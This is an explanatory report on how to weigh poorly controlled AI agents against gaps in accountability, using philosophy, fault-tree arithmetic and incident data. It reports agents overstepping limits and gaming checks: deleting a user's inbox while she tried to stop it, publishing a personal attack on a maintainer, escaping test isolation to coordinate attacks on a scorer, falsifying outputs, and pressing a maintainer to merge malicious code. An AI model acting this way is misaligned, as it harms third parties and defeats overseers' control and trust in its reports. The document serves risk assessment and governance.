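# Weighing inadequate control of AI agents against gaps in accountability: risk assessment and decision methods

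## What are the two harms, and why must they be weighed against each other?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting on other systems, with little direction at each step. For example, an agent can buy a train ticket, enter the trip in a calendar and file the expense claim, whereas a chatbot only answers a question about train times. Agents can do harm because nobody adequately controls them. AI systems can also do harm that no person or organisation has to explain, repair or pay for. Anyone who deploys, insures or regulates agents has one budget for both problems, and a measure that reduces one may do little for the other.

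### The terms

Jordi Weinstock, who lectures on law at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* that the most important feature of an agent is its direct effect on the world. This matters legally because a system that can act on the world can also damage it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) says that the user keeps "goal autonomy" and hands over "solution autonomy" to the agent. For example, a user might set the goal of getting a cheaper phone contract, and the agent then chooses how to get it, which may include cancelling the old contract a week before the new one starts.

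The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer puts it to use and sets its permissions, meaning the accounts, files and tools it can access. A deployer who runs an agent day to day is called its operator.

Control is the practical ability to limit, correct or stop what an agent does before serious harm results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way and includes adjusting and halting a system. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was using an agent that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program, and had told it to confirm with her before acting on her inbox. It deleted hundreds of her emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), and her repeated attempts to stop it remotely failed. In her own post, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta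 AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she describes having to run to her computer. She had the authority to stop the agent but no practical means of doing so until she got there. Loss of control is a far more extreme failure than Yue's, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

Accountability is a relation in which one party has to explain what happened, another can judge the explanation, and the judgement can bring consequences. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, take this definition from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says more plainly that those who hold a party to account can ask it for information, discuss the answer with it and sanction it. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a food-ordering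 agent that fails to consider a customer's wheat or soy allergy. Accountability exists if the customer can find the business behind the agent, learn from its records where the allergy warning went missing, and get some redress.

The agent cannot fill this role itself because, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, nobody can sue it or send it to prison. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that a human who expects to suffer for a mistake takes care beforehand, whereas the consequences of an AI system's mistake fall outside the process that selected the action. An answerable party is therefore a person or organisation that others can identify and compel to explain, repair or pay. An accountability gap exists when a harm, or a standing risk of harm, has no such party.

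Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. When an Air Canada chatbot offered a customer a discount that the airline did not want to honour, the customer sued. Weinstock uses this as his example of a low-harm case with a clear owner, although a chatbot barely counts as an agent. Reed and colleagues point out that an owner's legal responsibility for a machine depends on whether the owner could foresee the risk and what precautions the owner took. A known operator can therefore owe an explanation but no money.

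Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A bookkeeping agent that misfiles a receipt every week poses a likely but trivial harm, while one that might someday wipe the ledger poses an unlikely but grave one. Which is the greater risk depends on how one combines probability and severity. Multiplying them is common, but other methods are also defensible.

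### Four cases

In an ordinary organisation, the people who control a process are also accountable for it. Reed and colleagues describe regulation as based on the assumption that holding them accountable is fair. An agent that chooses its own means weakens the link between control and accountability, as does an agent whose owner nobody can find. Control may be adequate or inadequate, and someone may or may not be accountable, which gives four combinations.

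| | Answerable party present | Answerable party absent |
|---|---|---|
| Control adequate | A trading agent can spend up to a fixed sum between two dates, and a register names its owner. | A shopping agent with an unbreakable spending cap keeps running after its owner's death. It sends a customer the wrong parcel, and nobody owes her a refund. |
| Control inadequate | An email agent deletes its user's inbox while she tries to stop it. Everyone knows whose agent it is. | A coding agent publishes an attack on a stranger. Its operator has barely supervised it and stays anonymous. |

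The trading agent comes from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes digital identity papers for agents. The scheme keeps two records. An ownership record ties the agent to the human responsible for it, and a delegation record states what the agent may do and for how long. In the worked example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. Someone could fill in the ownership record perfectly and still delegate recklessly, or delegate carefully and leave the ownership record incomplete.

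Yue's case is a clear example of inadequate control but a slightly odd one for accountability, because the operator and the victim were the same person. The OpenAI agents that broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed an outsider, and the company behind them was known.

The coding agent, another OpenClaw agent, used the name MJ Rathbun and offered code to matplotlib, a prominent Python library. A maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The operator stayed hidden for about a week (six days by Shambaugh's count, somewhat longer by that of Nguyen and colleagues) and then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's account, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), includes the operator's description of the set-up. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine,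 which protected the operator's personal data but not strangers. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it. These are one victim's estimates, and he had no logs beyond the agent's public activity. They still matter for the table. If the operator did direct the attack, somebody controlled the agent and used it to do harm, and the whole problem was that the operator had not been identified.

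The shopping agent with the spending cap is hypothetical, but its parts exist. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that executes according to fixed rules, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that such a contract can enforce a spending limit. The limit holds without an operator standing by. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives three ways an agent can end up with no traceable owner: an owner loses an agent that carries no identifying information, much as people lose a pet without a tag; an agent creates another agent with no link back to itself; or an owner makes an untraceable agent on purpose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that owners may die or hide behind shell companies. Control in this case is "adequate" only in the sense that the agent can't do serious harm, and the customer has still lost what she paid for her parcel.

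Even when every contributor to an AI agent is known, there may be no one who must answer for the harm it causes. Nguyen and colleagues list the parties behind an OpenClaw agent as the framework's developers, the companies that supply the models, plug-in developers, platforms and individual operators. The program's licence disclaims liability for all of these parties. A victim may be able to name them all and still find that each can blame another.

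### Why a choice arises

Firms and governments can use money, permissions, design effort and legal rules to limit what agents do or to make sure that somebody answers for them. Singapore's framework for agents, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the world, treats these two aims separately. The summary in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), puts limits on agents' autonomy and on their access to tools and data under one heading and human accountability under another.

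Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whoever owns it, but they also limit what it can do for its user. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust* describes an agent in scientific computing that needs broad access to rescue a project's work, but the same access endangers the project's saved checkpoints, data permissions and computing time. A firm that wants the rescue has to accept some of that risk, and it will probably accept more if a solvent operator is accountable for the agent.

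Tracing, by contrast, helps identify who is responsible for an agent's actions but leaves its permissions unchanged. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) assumes that the company hosting a language model keeps a time-limited log of every call to the model and the account that made it. After a scam phone call, for example, the police or a platform's abuse team can ask for the account behind the agent. The possibility of being traced may also make operators more careful.

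Some measures improve both control and accountability. When a person must approve an agent's important steps, that person can stop the agent and can later explain why it went ahead. Singapore's framework lists these checkpoints under accountability, but they are also a form of control. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), one corporate practitioner insists on human validation before an agent changes the settings on machinery, and others fear agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to switch them off. The practitioners also report that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and every decision. Because attention is limited, a firm that spreads it thinly may end up with what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility, where a named person lacks the authority to intervene, so accountability is weak and there is no control.

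### One agent, three options

Suppose a service uses an AI agent to manage software and payments for small firms, such as a bakery, a dental practice and a garage. The agent installs updates, renews licences and pays suppliers' invoices. Its designers can build it in three ways.

In Option A, the agent has wide permissions and a known operator. It can change any software on a client's machines and pay any supplier from the client's account. It does a lot of useful work unattended, but it can also install a faulty update on every machine in one night, or pay everything in a client's account to someone who forged an invoice. If either happens, the clients can turn to the operator, which is insured.

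Option B gives the agent narrow permissions but runs it on a distributed network that nobody operates. The agent can install updates only from a fixed list and can pay only approved suppliers, up to a limit that the network's code enforces. If the agent makes a mistake one night, it costs each client little, but nobody will refund the loss, and nobody can explain the error or change the rules if a supplier moves to a new bank. Under the definition of control, B limits the agent in advance but gives up the ability to correct or stop it, so whoever writes the limits has to get them right at the start.

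Option C has narrow permissions and a known operator. Clients pay extra to cover the operator's staff and insurance, and they still do by hand whatever the agent cannot do.

C costs more than A or B, so a client has to ask how much worse A and B are. A client who cannot afford C has to choose between a larger possible loss for which somebody will be held accountable and a smaller one for which nobody will. A regulator faces the same question with more people's money at stake.

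Option B is technically plausible. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) reports that anyone, including a program, can already buy computing power on some networks without an account or a company. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, describe Spore.fun, a real experiment that began in 2024, in which agents on a blockchain hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a work of speculative design built around an invented technical standard from 2035, so its forecasts deserve less weight. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* also relies on Spore.fun, so the two works supply only one live case between them. The Spore.fun agents were far from narrow. They exploited quirks in the platforms they used, and their behaviour diverged over the generations. Option B would combine this kind of infrastructure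 with tight limits, a combination that Spore.fun did not test.

### Two bodies of research

Most research addresses only one of the two harms. Control is largely a topic of the AI safety literature, and accountability of the AI ethics literature. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and only 609 of the papers used the vocabulary of both. This evidence is indirect, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and co-authorship is different from subject matter. About half of the authors with two or more papers had also used terms from both fields somewhere in their work.

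Other work also tends to treat control and accountability separately. Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to loss of control but leave accountability, along with fairness and privacy, to other assessments. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) finds that researchers who study multi-agent systems have engaged little with other fields' work on accountability and often use the word without defining it. Lawyers are a partial exception. Reed and colleagues discuss control and responsibility together, but they focus on how to rejoin the two, which does not help a garage owner choose between A and B.

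Comparing the three options therefore requires drawing on several fields. Safety research and incident records can help estimate how often agents go wrong and how badly. The economics of liability bears on the value of having someone to sue, and moral philosophy bears on whether a wrong is worse when nobody is held accountable for it. Decision theory bears on how to choose when most of these quantities are uncertain.

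## Is a lack of accountability a separate harm, or only a sign of poor control?

If nobody answers for an agent's harm only because nobody controlled the agent well, an assessor who lists poor control and the lack of accountability as separate harms is counting one problem twice, and money spent on control will reduce both. Philosophers have argued over this since 2004, mostly using the term "responsibility gap" for cases where blame for a machine's harm would be fitting but nobody can fairly bear it. A responsibility gap is narrower than an accountability gap because it concerns only blame, and much of the disagreement depends on which of the two a writer means.

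### Matthias's dilemma

The term comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that society must either stop using machines that learn or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

Matthias starts from the premise that a person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it has the control this condition requires and takes on the responsibility. If the machine behaves in some other way, the manufacturer is at fault. In Matthias's example, a man who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

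A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so no manual can describe what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually approach the best average waiting time. But the system learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of the design, and nobody can find them in advance by reading a neural network's connection weights. A human supervisor would not solve the problem, because people use such machines where the machines are faster or better informed than they are, or where no expert is available. Nobody therefore has enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed for what it does. Matthias considers it unrealistic to give up these machines, so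 the gap in accountability remains.

Two of Matthias's footnotes raise possibilities that his dilemma leaves out. In one, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. In the other, he notes that society spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxation and insurance. So a person can be responsible for releasing a machine whose particular actions she did not control, and a victim can receive money even if nobody is to blame. Both possibilities are easy to miss because Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. In The Irish Times (2023), he says that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. The gap he describes there sounds more like a failure to enforce rules against known parties than a consequence of machine learning.

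### Sparrow's killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about AI-directed weapons and concludes that armies should give them up. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and a system that learns from experience can make choices they never predicted. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order long-range artillery fire, but the more the weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to punish him for what it selects. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear the blame.

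Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons would hold even if they rarely made mistakes. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who that is and what the reasons were. On this view, having no one to hold responsible is a wrong in addition to the death. Sparrow also makes the practical argument that armies would fight less lawfully if courts could not identify war criminals. An assessor could count that argument under control because it concerns future deaths, so only the relatives' entitlement supports treating a lack of accountability as a separate harm.

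Someone could also volunteer to take the blame. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robots do. The relatives would then have somebody to confront, although the volunteer might not know why the robot fired either. Someone can therefore be accountable without any improvement in control.

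### Several gaps under one name

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the culpability gap Matthias described is only one of four. They think this gap is older than learning machines, because large bureaucracies have long spread decisions over so many people that nobody deserves the blame. The other three gaps concern explanations to the people around us, explanations by public bodies, and the duty to prevent harm. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers and lawyers on safety assurance (the work of showing that a system is acceptably safe), adds a distinction between the responsibility gap, where nobody deserves moral blame, and the liability gap, where the victim bears the loss.

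| Gap | What is missing | Example | Would a safer agent close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | A crash of an automated car that no individual could predict or prevent | Partly. There are fewer crashes, but some may still be nobody's fault. |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the reasons for an action | A doctor cannot tell a patient how software reached its diagnosis | No. Accurate software can still be opaque. |
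| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A private contractor will not disclose why its welfare software failed | No. The obstacles are secrecy and outsourcing. |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | A manager looks only at a product's technical benefits | Closing this gap is what makes the agent safer. |
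| Liability | A party with a legal duty to compensate | A delivery robot injures someone, who pays her own medical bills | No. It depends on the law. |

The liability gap shows most clearly how accountability can change while control stays the same. In English law, as Burton and colleagues described it in 2019, an employer must compensate the victim of an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. If an autonomous system replaces the employee, the victim loses this claim, because only a legal person can commit the wrong it depends on. The victim must instead show that the employer was careless in choosing or maintaining the system, or pursue the manufacturer, who has a defence if the defect arose after the sale. That defence is especially useful to the maker of a system that keeps learning. Victims are therefore worse off even if the system is as safe as the employee was.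 The UK Parliament dealt with this problem for automated vehicles in 2018 by making insurers liable, which required no change to the vehicles.

Accountability also affects how carefully people work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that designers and operators who can legitimately avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm. If so, a lack of accountability sometimes causes poor control, and an assessor will already have counted part of the resulting harm in the estimate of how often the agent fails.

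### The reply: control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist, restating an argument they first published in 2023. They define such a gap by two conditions: an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, and no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue that these conditions contradict each other:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
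2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it to someone, and there is no gap.

A critic can dispute the second step. A debt remains due when the debtor is bankrupt, and a wrong may likewise merit blame that nobody is in a position to bear. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also make a more practical argument that does not depend on that step. They claim anyone who thinks she has found a responsibility gap has probably overlooked one of two possibilities.

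One possibility is that nobody is to blame. A sober driver with the sun in her eyes may hit a cyclist without being negligent, so no blame is due and none is missing. The other possibility is that someone is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver can't steer properly, but he could have decided earlier not to drive. Someone other than the person who caused the harm can also be indirectly to blame, such as a saboteur who tampered with the driver's car. For AI systems, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks look for indirect blame among the "enablers", who include designers, manufacturers and regulators. If a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame. If a company deploys a machine to escape blame, that motive makes the company blameworthy.

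Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also reject Sparrow's comparison with a human soldier, who would face a war-crimes charge for the same bombing. They say that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and that we do not think blame is missing when a young child does harm. This reply is harder to accept in Sparrow's own example of child soldiers, because few people would be satisfied to hear that the child was blameless. They could answer that the adults who armed the child are indirectly to blame.

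On their account, the control gap is what should worry us. An agent has one when its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. In practice, it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type, and the limit may be stricter for machines than for people. The gap exists whether or not an accident happens, just as a drunk driver is dangerous even if he gets home safely. Enablers have a duty to close the gap, which they can do by giving the machine moral competence (if that is possible), letting human operators intervene effectively, adding safety barriers, or restricting where it operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

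The philosophers Simpson and Müller argue that nobody need be culpable when a bridge collapses despite every reasonable precaution, and that the same is true of AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this depends on knowing which risks are acceptable. Engineers have settled what precautions are reasonable for bridges, but this is still disputed for AI systems whose behaviour emerges from the work of several companies.

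Veluwenkamp, one of the two philosophers who moved the debate from responsibility to control, has since proposed replacing the old concept of a responsibility gap with two separate, more precise ones (*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, 2025). An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a "control misalignment" is a fault in how control is distributed. The case of MJ Rathbun, a coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, shows why the first concept is useful. Even if the agent's anonymous operator was indirectly to blame from the start, that did not help the maintainer while he could not find out who the operator was.

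### Two cases that control does not settle

Suppose a bakery's payment agent meets every reasonable safety standard. One night an invoice arrives in a format nobody could have anticipated, and the agent pays $800 to a stranger, who disappears with it. Nobody was careless, so Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would treat this like the sober driver's accident, with no control gap and no missing blame. The bakery gets its $800 back only if the operator's contract promises to refund such errors. The agent poses the same risk with or without that promise, so an estimate of control cannot distinguish between the two situations.

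Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could accept this, since their argument is about blame and they acknowledge other useful conceptions of a responsibility gap. Their reply would reduce the whole comparison to a question of control only if accountability meant nothing more than blame. But the law often requires people to pay for harms that were not their fault, as when employers are liable for harm their employees cause.

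An assessor could reasonably keep a single measure by treating a loss that isn't refunded as a more severe harm than one that is. She would still have to find out how likely a refund is, which depends on contracts, insurance and courts and can't be learned by testing the agent.

Explanations are a harder case. Matthias discusses software that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, intended for places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Suppose it makes fewer mistakes than any local doctor but wrongly classifies a woman's sample as cancerous. A public fund might compensate her for the unnecessary treatment, but she also wants to know why the software classified her sample that way, and nobody can tell her.

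Whether she has suffered a second harm depends on why explanations matter. If they matter only because they reveal faults and help engineers prevent the next false alarm, the estimate of future risk already accounts for the lack of one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think explanations also matter because giving and receiving reasons is part of how people live together as responsible adults. Sparrow's argument about the relatives of the dead supports this view. These are moral claims that no experiment will settle. They also seem much stronger for a death or a cancer diagnosis than for a lost parcel, so an assessor who accepts them should give an unexplained harm more weight the graver it is.

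A defender of the control view could also argue that a risk is morally acceptable only if the victims can obtain an explanation and a refund. Every accountability gap would then be a control gap by definition. But the assessor's work would not change, because she would still have to check separately for explanations and refunds before calling the risk acceptable.

### Accountability asymmetry

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, written in August 2026 by Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, examines what accountability does before an action, rather than what happens to victims. He uses "accountability asymmetry" to mean that the consequences of an AI system's mistake fall on the organisation around it, not on the component that selected the action.

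DeBardeleben's main example is a simulation that keeps failing. Loosening a numerical tolerance would let it finish, but may hide a real error in the physics. A scientist who does this knowingly risks her career. An agent might predict the consequences just as well and loosen the tolerance anyway, because its task was to get the simulation to finish. Engineers can retrain the agent or shut it down afterwards, but DeBardeleben regards this as repair rather than punishment. He also doesn't recommend giving agents something to lose, since an agent with an interest in its own survival might conceal its faults or resist being switched off.

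He distinguishes alignment, accountability and liability, which people often treat as interchangeable. Alignment makes a model tend to act as intended. Accountability makes a person's future depend on her present decisions. Liability gives the deployer or vendor a reason to prevent and repair harm. A model may be well aligned although nobody is accountable for it, or badly aligned although the company running it is fully liable.

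The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates the difference between poor control and a lack of accountability. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had weakened its tendency to refuse such tasks, and had relied on containment that failed. The company was known and had a great deal to lose, but this did not stop the intrusion while it was under way.

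DeBardeleben considers the objection that autopilots and medical devices are not accountable either, and that we regulate the companies behind them instead. He thinks this is partly right, because a liable company has good reason to limit an agent's permissions and require independent approval for risky changes. If it does so, its liability affects what the agent can do. But he argues that the company has to build these controls before the agent acts, because paying afterwards does not stop the action. His argument is conceptual. He does not measure how much the fear of consequences improves human decisions, and he concedes that this pressure is often weak. The difference between a scientist and an agent may therefore be smaller in practice than his example suggests.

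### One quantity or two?

On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's 2024 account, an assessor only has to estimate whether the agent's risk exceeds the acceptable level. Matthias also starts from a single cause, the loss of control, but his argument yields two harms, since society suffers the accident and must then either blame nobody or blame someone unjustly. Sparrow's position requires no second estimate, because he treats the possibility of holding someone responsible as a condition of using weapons, and no reduction in mistakes can make up for its absence. Under Veluwenkamp's 2025 revision, an assessor would look for two things, and under the classifications of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci and of Burton and colleagues, for more. DeBardeleben's argument implies two estimates that affect each other.

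Treating a lack of accountability as a separate harm can reverse a decision. Of the payment agent designs in the previous section, Option A has wide permissions and an insured operator, and Option B has narrow permissions and no operator. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has a 2 per cent chance of one serious failure in a year. A failure under A costs a client $10,000, which the operator refunds, and a failure under B costs $500, which nobody refunds. Before refunds, the expected loss is $200 a year for A and $10 for B, so an assessor who looks only at control will choose B. After refunds, the client's expected loss is nothing under A and $10 under B, so the client may well choose A if the fees are similar. A regulator has reason to look at the loss both before and after refunds, because a refund only moves the loss to the operator and its insurer.

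The case for estimating control and accountability separately is stronger, provided that the two estimates do not overlap. If a known, liable operator takes more care, the benefit belongs in the estimate of how often the agent fails, and only to the extent that the operator has installed better controls. The accountability estimate should cover the money that victims do not recover after a failure, the explanations they cannot get, and the people they cannot identify. The assessor can leave out blame, since Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are probably right that some harms are nobody's fault.

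## How is the harm from inadequately controlled agents estimated?

Nobody has measured how often a payment agent like Option A, with its wide permissions and insured operator, fails seriously in a year. The 2 per cent in the comparison with Option B was invented, so an assessor has to estimate the real figure. She describes the hazard, lists what must go wrong for it to happen, and gives each item a probability. She then estimates how bad the outcome would be and whether anyone could reverse it, and states how wrong her answer might be. The arithmetic is simple, but good probabilities are much harder to find because agents are new and most of the evidence comes from tests that differ from ordinary use.

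### A fault tree for a payment agent

To estimate the probability of harm, assessors need to specify the harm, the victim and the period. "The agent might misbehave" is too vague, but they could estimate the probability that the agent will send more than $5,000 of a client's money to a fraudster within a year and that the client will never get it back.

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from this outcome and works back to the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must all happen. A criminal could fool the payment agent with a forged invoice, or could hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues consider prompt injection particularly hard to defend against because it arrives in material that neither the user nor the developer controls.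 Either trick is enough to fool the agent, so an OR gate joins them. The client loses the money only if an automatic check and one of the operator's employees both then miss the payment, so these events go under an AND gate.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that in any year the agent has a 6 per cent chance of accepting a forged invoice and a 4 per cent chance of obeying a hidden instruction. The chance that it does at least one of these is 1 − (0.94 × 0.96), or about 9.8 per cent. If the automatic check misses one bad payment in ten and the employee misses one in five, the chance of a loss is 0.098 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.2 per cent. That is about one client in 500 each year.

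The last multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make the others more likely. In practice they often share a cause. If the automatic check runs on the same language model as the agent, a bad invoice that gets past one will often get past the other. If the employee relies on a summary that the model wrote, she may be misled too. The assessor therefore needs the chance that the check misses a bad invoice the agent has accepted, and the chance that the employee misses one that both have accepted. Suppose these are 50 and 40 per cent. The chance of a loss is then 0.098 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 2 per cent, ten times the first answer. Testing each check separately on a random sample of bad payments would not reveal this dependence.

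Shared causes also affect how losses are spread over time. An operator with 500 clients, each with a 2 per cent chance of a loss each year, will average ten losses a year. If the losses are independent, a year with more than 20 is very unlikely. If the whole 2 per cent comes from one possible fault in the shared software, the operator will, on average, have no losses in 49 years out of 50 and 500 losses in the other. The average is the same, but an operator that can refund ten clients may be unable to refund 500.

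### Seven hundred failures or one?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far real agents can be from acting independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

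The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an unsolvable task by mistake. They shared infrastructure, and once in contact, they divided up the work and gave each other assignments. An assessor could count this as 700 failures among tens of thousands of agents, or as one failure in one very large test. Neither count gives the rate at which the next thousand agents would fail, since many of the 700 might never have attacked anyone without the message board. Most of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

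The counts have other limits. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, attributes most of the activity to an internal OpenAI model and only about 5 per cent to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators saw were small and easy to notice, but anyone who counts failures from an agent's logs has to consider whether the agent could have altered the logs. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it provides no probability for the safeguards in a fault tree.

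### What tests can reveal about ordinary use

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the results as of 30 July. In six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and four of those runs affected the same organisation. The models were instructed to break into fictional targets and told in their prompts that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

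The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

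| Test runs | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all runs reviewed | 6 of 141,006 | about 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | about 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | about 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 | 1 in 35 |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | none seen |

AISI's overall rate is more than 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates were measured too differently to show that AISI's agents are 1,900 times as dangerous. Anthropic's total covers a wide range of evaluations in which a model could have reached the internet, while AISI's covers one difficult exercise with internet access deliberately allowed. Anthropic also counted only successful break-ins, while AISI counted attempts.

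AISI's runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. If the runs had been independent, the true rate for the exercise would probably lie between about 4 and 14 per cent, but the real uncertainty is wider.

Both organisations ran the models without some of the usual safeguards. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour, to measure what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI, AISI named several systems as out of scope but did not tell the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that it adds for public use. Anthropic maintains that these would have blocked the behaviour, which is plausible, but this is the company's own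 judgement about something that did not happen.

The AISI figure is therefore the chance of an unsanctioned action given a hard hacking task, an open internet connection and no filters. To turn it into a rate for ordinary use, an assessor has to multiply it by how often deployed agents face similar conditions and by how often the safeguards then fail. If one deployed run in 1,000 resembles the exercise and safeguards miss one harmful action in 20, the rate is 0.082 × 0.001 × 0.05, or about four in a million. A service with 10,000 runs a day would have an incident about every 24 days. But the two extra factors are guesses, and more runs of AISI's exercise would not make them more accurate.

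Agents could also cause more harm in ordinary use than in tests. Criminals attack deployed agents with prompt injections, and many users never read a transcript. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions. Errors in its prompts made some test tasks look impossible, and customers also set impossible tasks. In some of AISI's runs, though, agents acted out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

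A failure rate can also go out of date when the model changes. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model kept attacking after it recognised that a target was real, while the newest stopped when it recognised this. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases, but they are a reason not to apply one model's failure rate to its successor.

### What a clean test record is worth

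Suppose the developer of the payment agent runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure in each run is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by n after n independent tests without a failure.

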